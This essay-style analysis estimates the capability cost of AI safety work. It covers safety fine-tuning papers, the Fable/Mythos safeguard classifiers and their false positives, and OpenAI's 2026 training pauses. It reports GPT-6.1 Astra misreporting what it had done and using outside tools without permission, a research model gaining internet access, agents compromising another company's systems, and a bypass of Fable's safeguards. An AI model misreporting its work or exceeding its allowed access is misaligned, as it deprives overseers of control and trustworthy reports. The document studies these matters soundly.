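If training on unfamiliar text is what damages reasoning, reinforcement learning has an advantage, because the model learns from its own answers. It also lets a developer reward correct reasoning and safe behaviour in the same run. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained an 8B DeepSeek model on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them and 3,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this mixture raised the share of safe answers on one test from 57.8 to 96.8 percent, while accuracy on MATH500 went from 81.0 to 82.2 percent. Imitation training on the same mixture raised the share of safe answers only to 73.5 percent, but it didn't lower the MATH500 score either. This suggests that the lack of reasoning problems in the training data, more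 than imitation itself, caused much of the loss in *Safety Tax*.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take this approach further:

1. **Warm-up.** The model imitates 100 examples in which a stronger model assesses a harmful request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses and suggests something safe.
2. **Choice of problems.** The researchers test the warmed-up model on a large pool of harmful requests and reasoning problems. They drop the ones it already handles well and favour those of moderate difficulty.
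3. **Rewards.** During reinforcement learning, another AI system scores each response to a harmful request on whether the chain of thought assesses safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Mathematics and programming problems earn a reward for correct solutions.
4. **Conflict removal.** At each step, the researchers calculate the change to the parameters that would most improve safety (g_s) and the change that would most improve reasoning (g_r). If the two conflict, they remove the part of g_s that opposes g_r.

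The fourth step uses a short formula. When the inner product g_s·g_r is negative, the safety update becomes

g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²)·g_r

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4). The inner product is −3, so the formula adds 3 to the first component and gives (0, 4). The safety update no longer works against reasoning and keeps four fifths of its length. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining tax comes only from curvature, which matters little when steps are small. But the proof covers only performance on the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mixture, not other skills.

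They tested the method on three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The safety score below averages eight measures, and the general score averages five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. (For the 14B model's starting safety, the paper prints 65.8, but the eight scores average 60.8.)

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
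| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

On average, safety training no longer lowers performance, but it still does in some cases. For example, the 7B model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on a programming test even though the training included programming problems. Conflict removal explains only part of the result. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on the programming test. The 7B safety scores come from a version that refused 48 percent of harmless requests in over-refusal tests. Another version refused only 22 percent but was slightly less safe.

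These before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models were also trained on reasoning. Sun and colleagues define the tax at each step by comparing the joint update with an update on reasoning alone, but their main results compare the finished model with the starting model. If reasoning training alone would have raised the 14B model's score to 76, for example, the safety training lowered its score by about 2 points, and the table would still show a small gain. Peng and colleagues' mathematics scores have the same problem.

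The starting model matters too. Training on STAR-1 data lowered benchmark scores by 17 points for s1.1's 7B version in Xie and colleagues' tests, but by only 4 points for DeepSeek's 7B model in Sun and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap, but the loss from even a single safety dataset clearly varies.

Better methods can reduce the loss of performance but require more computing during development. DirectRefusal training took Huang and colleagues ten minutes on eight chips. Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips for 500 training steps. The share of safe responses rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent on one test, and the share with properly safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

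### Evidence from developers

Apart from that run, nearly all these experiments have academic budgets and add safety training to small open models that someone else has already finished. A large developer can include safety data at every stage of training and adjust the data mixture when a score drops.

DeepSeek's own figures show no overall loss from the last stage of R1's training, which combined rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness. During that stage, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 79.8 percent on AIME and from 95.4 to 97.3 percent on MATH500. GPQA barely changed, and the score on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese fell from 66.9 to 63.7. The amount of safety training may have been small. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when training went on longer, and the company rates R1's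 safety as moderate. DeepSeek knowingly accepted one small loss in performance by rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which made the reasoning easier for people to read.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, came closer to isolating safety training. The team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only, leaving out reasoning problems. It rewarded one version for safety alone, and the other for both safety and helpfulness, with a penalty for refusing. The scores are percentages, measured with the chain of thought switched on.

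| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe responses | AIME 2025 | Programming | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 59.0 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Safety reward only | 100.0 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Safety and helpfulness rewards | 97.4 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The version trained with only a safety reward refused about 95 percent of requests, which made it useless as a product, but it could still do mathematics. The more usable version lost 2 points on AIME, 1 in programming and almost 5 on GPQA. The Qwen team describes it as retaining high general capability, which is fair for mathematics and programming but a little generous for GPQA. Its losses are still far smaller than the 31 points in *Safety Tax*, although neither safety stage contained reasoning problems. This fits the idea that a model loses less capability when it learns from its own answers, but the two studies also used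 different models and data.

The clearest example of a shifted curve comes from OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, with the same amount of safety training and the same other data. One version learned when to refuse, while the other learned to be as helpful as it safely could, with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer therefore earns 0 however helpful it is, while a safe general explanation might earn 0.6 and a bare refusal perhaps 0.2.

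On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the second version's safe answers were more helpful. It was also safer than the first on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Both versions had safety training, and the experiment didn't measure mathematics or programming. It therefore shows how much a better method can help, but not whether safety training weakens other abilities compared with no safety training.

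## One model with and without safeguards: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Experiments that retrain a model always compare two networks, which can differ in more than their safety training. Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold a single network as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but Claude Mythos 5 is only for vetted organizations, at first mainly ones that defend critical software. Anthropic says the two have the same parameters, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse. The company kept this arrangement for later versions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise describes the safeguards as the only difference.

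If both products take the same test under the same conditions, the gap between their scores shows how much Fable's extra safeguards reduce its performance. Both products went through the same harmlessness training, so any capability lost there would lower both scores and not show up in the gap.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable's extra safeguards are mainly classifiers that screen requests and answers. At launch they covered four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, or using a model's answers to train a copy of it. When a classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 in June) answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice. Developers who call Fable from their own software get a refusal by default in that case, but they can turn on the fallback to a weaker model.

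Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, which it calls a safety margin. Even so, it found that fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the rest.

Suppose the classifiers flag a share r of the tasks in a test. On those tasks, Mythos would average a score of m and the fallback model averages b. With the fallback on, the safeguards lower Fable's score by

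r·(m − b)

With the fallback off, a refusal scores zero, so the loss is r·m. A better fallback model therefore reduces the loss only for people who use the fallback.

Unlike the other restrictions, those on distillation and on frontier AI development can slow down rivals. In Jensen and colleagues' model, for example, a developer's chance of winning rises when its rivals' performance falls. Anthropic's stated reason is safety, since other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The restrictions can both slow rivals and reduce this risk. Anthropic at first limited help with frontier AI development without telling users. It estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and soon made the limit visible and apologized, according to Fortune (2026).

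### Anthropic's side-by-side scores

Anthropic has published scores for both products on a few tests. The Opus column shows the company's best model at the time outside the Fable and Mythos line, which was Opus 4.8 in June, Opus 5 in September and Opus 5.5 in November.

| Test and version | Mythos | Fable | Opus | Fable minus Mythos | Fable minus Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (5) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | −0.3 | +10.8 |
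| SWE-bench Verified (5) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (5) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (5) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | −3.7 | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (5.1) | 60.9 | 55.8 | 52.3 | −5.1 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (5.2) | 75.3 | 74.6 | 58.7 | −0.7 | +15.9 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on the two SWE-bench tests, where a model must fix problems in real software, or on OSWorld-Verified, where it must operate a computer. They made more difference on Terminal-Bench, where the model works by typing commands. On version 2.1 of that test, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

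The loss on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is larger than the fallback rate alone can explain. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos on the whole test, so handing it a random 20.9 percent of the attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. The actual loss was 3.7 points, or about 18 points when averaged over only the flagged attempts. Perhaps the classifiers flagged the tasks on which Mythos had the biggest advantage, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task itself lowers performance. Some of the loss could also be due to chance, which could easily shift the gap by two points with only 445 attempts per product.

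Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so the true loss could plausibly be from almost nothing to 10 points. In the previous generation, Fable 5 also scored about 3 points lower than Mythos 5 on the same test (42 versus 45 percent). Because both gaps are in the same direction, the loss is less likely to be just noise.

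In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains no cybersecurity, so Fable lost these points on work the cyber safeguards were never meant to block. That may be right for tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, but the test also includes computational biology, which Fable's biology safeguards are meant to cover. paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that earlier, less precise cyber safeguards flagged. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5.1's customers may have lost less than the table suggests.

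Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points for version 5.2 on a test of scientific work. This is indistinguishable from zero, since the standard error on that test in September was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Nor does the small gap show that the safeguards improved after version 5.1, because the 5.1 comparison used a different test.

The tests where the safeguards matter most have scores for Mythos but not for Fable. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. In June, Mythos 5 scored 84 to 93 percent, depending on how many working sessions it had, compared with 79 to 88 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block this kind of task. In November, it published cybersecurity and protein design scores only for Mythos. The average gap in the table is therefore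 smaller than it would be if these tests were included.

In a race, a developer's lead matters more than its score. The safeguards removed 4 percent of Mythos 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 70 percent of its lead over Opus 4.8. They also cut its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4 in OpenAI's own software, from 4.6 points to 0.9. On SWE-bench Pro, the model was more than 21 points ahead of GPT-5.5 with or without safeguards. A customer choosing a coding assistant could therefore consider the safeguards negligible if its work was closer to SWE-bench Pro, or a reason to try a competitor if its work was closer to Terminal-Bench.

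### Scoring a refusal

Anthropic let a few outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute, test Mythos 5. The independent companies and researchers who run public benchmarks could test only Fable, and they had to decide what to do when it refused. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results from June.

The company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into one index. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers toward Fable's score, and Fable came first with 64.9.

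Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |

On GPQA Diamond, the change in scoring moved Fable from second place to 94th. The difference between the two columns is r·b in the notation above, the share of all questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. It doesn't measure the gap between Fable and Mythos, because both columns describe Fable. The performance tax with fallback is r·(m − b), so a better fallback model makes Vals AI's difference larger and the tax smaller.

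The safeguards probably lowered scores on GPQA Diamond only slightly for anyone who had the fallback on. Mythos 5 scored 94.1 percent in Anthropic's own tests, about 1 point above Fable's score with fallback at Vals AI. The comparison is rough because different organizations ran the two tests. A developer who left the fallback off would have lost nearly 39 points by the same comparison. Fable must have refused at least 38 percent of the questions, or about 40 percent if Opus answered the refused ones about as well as the combined system answered the whole test.

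The tiny difference in the overall index is harder to interpret. Fable may have refused very few of those tasks, in which case customers would hardly notice the safeguards. Or Opus may have failed most of the tasks that Fable refused, and customers could lose a lot if Mythos would have succeeded at them.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI systems on long tasks whose results can be checked, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it finished alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Where Opus took over, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. The difference between 22.8 and 17.6 percent doesn't reliably measure how much switching lowered performance, because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

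Fable's combined pass rate was 22.0 percent, against 24.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Fable was also a little behind on tasks the safeguards didn't affect, so the safeguards don't fully explain its place in the ranking. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35 percent of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6 percent and the rest had 22.8 percent, the average would be 21.0 percent, not 22.0 percent. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals differently.

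How often the safeguards intervene depends mostly on what people ask, as the June figures show.

| What the figure covers | Share that fell back or drew a refusal |
|---|---|
| Sessions with Anthropic's customers | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | About 8% |
| Attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

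These rates also measure different things. A session can contain dozens of requests, and it counts as flagged if even one of them is flagged. Customers who learn which questions trigger the classifiers may take those questions elsewhere, which would lower the share of flagged sessions without making the safeguards less restrictive.

Changes in scoring can also distort comparisons between versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the score on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, rose from 17.1 percent for Fable 5 to 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while an Opus model finished the flagged tasks for Fable 5.1, so some of the improvement may come from the change in scoring.

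### False positives since June

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, so people asking about their own lab results often got an answer from Opus instead. False positives then rose in July and fell in August and September.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged |
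| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests |
| September 1 | Updated cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives |

The August improvement came mostly from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes consulting experts, rewriting the rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses are allowed, and retraining the classifier on new data. The classifier still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could help either a doctor or a weapon maker. The change was mainly a shift to a better curve, in the sense used earlier, with less capability lost for about the same protection.

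The changes in July and September also moved Fable along the curve. In July, Anthropic blocked more and accepted more false positives. In September, it began letting Fable look for software vulnerabilities, but not write programs to exploit them. Anthropic attributes part of the 60 percent reduction to the September change. A classifier that permits more will flag fewer legitimate requests, even if it is no better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

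The improvement also didn't help the customers whom the safeguards restricted most. After August, Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Fable 5.1's safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In November, many biology and cybersecurity queries to Fable 5.2 still went to weaker models.

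The loss on each flagged request can also change. Flagged biology queries now fall back to Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8, so b has risen for them. Flagged cybersecurity queries to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, but Fable has improved twice since then, so m − b has probably grown for those queries. A developer can therefore reduce its false positives and still lose more on each one.

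### The cost of running the classifiers

Benchmark scores don't measure the compute that classifiers use. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to its research, the January 2025 version added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. The January 2026 version added about 1 percent and refused 0.05 percent. It saved compute by checking every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sending only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

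Both burdens fell sharply within a year, yet five months later Fable's safeguards were triggering in up to 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05 percent, which counts requests rather than sessions. But Anthropic had also expanded what its classifiers blocked, from a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons to most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Better technique reduced the burden of a given level of protection, and the company then chose more protection. Someone who looked only at the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent would have expected the next safeguard to impose almost no burden.

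The safeguards also used staff time and put off some customers. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also required customers to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because this would have exposed its private questions. By September, eligible customers could use Fable without letting Anthropic keep this data.

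### Safeguards as a condition of release

All the losses so far come from comparing Fable with Mythos, but most people could not have bought Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It said it hoped to offer the same capability to everyone once it had developed strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

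On this reading, Fable should be compared with the Opus model that the public would otherwise have used. The return is then positive on every test in the table of side-by-side scores, from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 15.9 on Terminal-Bench-Science. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards lowered the public model's score by 3.7 points if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos without them, but raised it by 1.6 points if Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos from the public.

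The second assumption is plausible for the spring of 2026, because Anthropic did hold Mythos Preview back. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have continued to do so under more pressure. If a rival had released a similar model, Anthropic might have accepted weaker safeguards, and the relevant baseline would then have been a less restricted release instead of no release.

The gain over Opus depended on both training, which produced the capability, and the safeguards, which let the public use it. Removing either one would eliminate the gain, so each adds the full 1.6 points at the margin. Together they also add only 1.6 points, so it would be a mistake to credit the safeguards with the whole gain.

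A release condition makes the marginal return change abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic needed ten units of safeguard work before it would release the model. The first nine would not change what the public could use, but the tenth would permit the release and raise the best publicly available model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 82.7 to 84.3. The average return would be 0.16 points per unit, although no single unit would add that amount. An eleventh unit that widened the safety margin would probably lower the score, because the model would already be on sale and the classifiers would flag more harmless requests.

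Anthropic had some choice about how to meet its condition. A precise classifier takes longer to build than a broad one, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It launched with broad classifiers and refined them afterwards. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax to reduce the time-to-deployment tax. Most customers got the model sooner as a result, but it was little use for biologists' work.

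### The June withdrawal and July return

Something closer to a test of this argument came on June 12, three days after the launch, when the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

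Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns.

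The new classifier made Fable slightly worse than it was on June 11, but it restored almost all the value lost in the suspension. The suspension lasted 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year. If the classifier prevented another suspension of that length, it would be commercially worthwhile as long as it reduced the value of a year's use by less than 5 percent. This comparison ignores customers who left during the suspension and didn't come back.

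The episode is imperfect evidence that the classifier was necessary to end the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of security problems, and staff and computing power for joint research, any of which might have helped. On June 26, the government also let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, so limiting who could use the model was evidently enough in that case.

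The new classifier seems to have improved safety only slightly. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, the classifier blocked something people could already do with other tools. Anthropic benefited from the extra work almost entirely because it satisfied a government that could keep the product off the market.

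The return to safety work can therefore depend on who sets the conditions for release. Anthropic's own policy set them in April, and a government demand set them in June. A developer with a looser policy, or one outside the reach of US controls, could make the same improvement to its safeguards and gain no sales from it. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, this kind of return changes what a developer earns from its capability but doesn't change p.

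The difference between a product and the model behind it matters even more in a race to build better AI. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, so they had more capability to help them develop the next model than Fable's customers received. If safeguards lower Fable's Terminal-Bench score by a few points, Anthropic can lose sales, and so money for chips, but the underlying model is just as useful to its staff.

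## Pauses and delayed releases at OpenAI

Much of OpenAI's safety work in 2026 caused delays. The company twice stopped part of its training, and it held back a finished model. Leike's time-to-deployment tax covers the wait between having a pretrained model and having an aligned one, but these pauses also delayed models that OpenAI had not finished training. A delay doesn't show up in the benchmark scores of the model that is eventually released, so measuring its effect means estimating what the company would have had by the same date without it.

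### What OpenAI held back

The first pause followed what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

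The two-week figure covers only part of the disruption. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. It restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also delayed Astra's release to add safety testing. The model came out on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

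The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, traces the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. On September 28, OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press described this as a delay (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

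Some of the delay will recur. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that follows this rule may lose time on every large run, even if nothing goes wrong.

### From days to index points

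A delayed developer loses the progress it would otherwise have made:

capability lost ≈ length of the delay × rate of progress

The rate can come from capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score. METR, which evaluates AI models, has charted Anthropic's models on one such index, AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a comment on the forum LessWrong, in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year.

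At that rate, a complete two-week stop loses 29 × 14/365, or about 1.1 points. The 11 days from September 20 to October 1 lose another 0.9, for a total of 2.0 points over 25 days. For comparison, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that seemed to be different versions of the same pretrained model.

| Rate of progress | Lost in 14 days | Lost in 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 points a year | 0.6 | 1.0 |
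| 29 points a year | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 58 points a year | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The middle row is probably a little high for OpenAI, because it uses Anthropic's trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives capability scores for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149), which were released about 11 months apart. Those scores imply a rough rate of 24 points a year, or 1.6 points in 25 days, but two models are too few for a reliable trend, and the scores may not be on quite the same scale.

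All these figures assume that a pause stops all progress, but OpenAI's pauses didn't. If the paused work accounted for half of the company's progress, it lost 1 point over the 25 days instead of 2. The disruption also eased over time. OpenAI at first stopped its research clusters from running frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work project by project. The first days therefore probably did more damage than the later ones, so the average loss per day would overstate the loss from one more day. However, capability research may have recovered more slowly than the average suggests, because OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

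A developer can also make up some of the lost time. Lorica relays a warning from Anthropic that laboratories held below a limit on pretraining could use the wait to find better ways to train. Researchers whose runs are on hold can do the same. The developer can put the paused chips to other uses, too. Nine days before the second pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. If OpenAI could use the paused chips to serve customers, it recovered part of the loss as revenue.

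The safeguards that remain after a pause can slow progress more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model use it monitors. If all of OpenAI's research computing needed monitoring and the company bought no extra chips, it could do 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much research computing as before. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's models, that pace would fall by about 9 percent. At 29 points a year, that is a loss of 2.5 points every year, compared with a one-time loss of 2.0 points from both pauses combined. If only half of the computing needed monitoring, the loss would be about 1.4 points a year.

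### Why the same delay may cost more in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence of the company's rate of progress. It discloses OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

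*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss, measured as usual by the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A 25-day delay to pretraining would have forgone a reduction of about 0.0015 at the old rate and 0.011 at the new one. By this measure, a 25-day delay at the new rate loses as much progress as a delay of almost six months at the old rate.

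Multiplying the index points by seven as well would be a mistake. The August pause was in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. Reinforcement learning can add a great deal by itself. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so the 22-point difference between them must have come from something else, and Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

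The indices also show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR hypothesizes that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

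Part of the jump in pretraining may also come from a backlog of research. In another LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, 0.022 understates the underlying rate of progress and 0.156 overstates it. OpenAI would also have recovered from a delay far longer than either of the 2026 pauses, because research continued while the large training runs were stuck.

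Progress on the indices did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. According to nostalgebraist, the speed of progress on the ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. A week's delay now sets back overall capability more than it used to, and a doubling is a better-supported guess for the increase than a sevenfold rise. The sevenfold figure applies to a delay in pretraining, measured by its effect on the base model.

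### Behind schedule or behind rivals

The calculations so far compare OpenAI with its own schedule. In a race, its position relative to its rivals matters more. If two developers improve at the same rate, a delay changes the gap between them by

rate of progress × (own delay − rival's delay)

At 29 points a year, OpenAI falls 2.0 points further behind if it loses 25 days and a rival loses none. If the rival loses 14 days, OpenAI falls 0.9 points further behind. If both lose 25 days, the gap between them doesn't change, though customers get better models 25 days later. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a delay that lowers everyone's performance by the same percentage leaves those chances unchanged.

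OpenAI probably fell less far behind Anthropic than behind its own plans, because Anthropic also paused some work. OpenAI seemed to be slowing down alone in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause and said that Anthropic had since resumed most of the work.

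By the end of the year, the order may have reversed. InfoQ reported that Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks at the end of November. If both companies' delays had stopped all progress, Anthropic would have lost 17 days more than OpenAI, or about 1.4 points. The real figure could be quite different because all these pauses were partial and other rivals may not have paused.

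OpenAI regards pausing alone as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Pachocki proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

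Equal limits wouldn't necessarily cause equal delays. A laboratory that reached a limit on pretraining loss could keep improving its model with reinforcement learning, and laboratories that were better at this would be delayed less. Laboratories also reach a given limit at different times, so the leader would have to stop first and would lose some of its advantage as the others caught up, even if every laboratory kept the same promise.

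### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that delay may not be a pure loss of capability, though it has looked like one so far. Zeff reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

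Both faults would bother even customers who don't care about catastrophic risk. A company can't rely on an agent that misreports its work, and may have to pay someone to check everything the agent does. Correcting these faults could therefore have made the next model more valuable, in which case part of the delay was ordinary product development.

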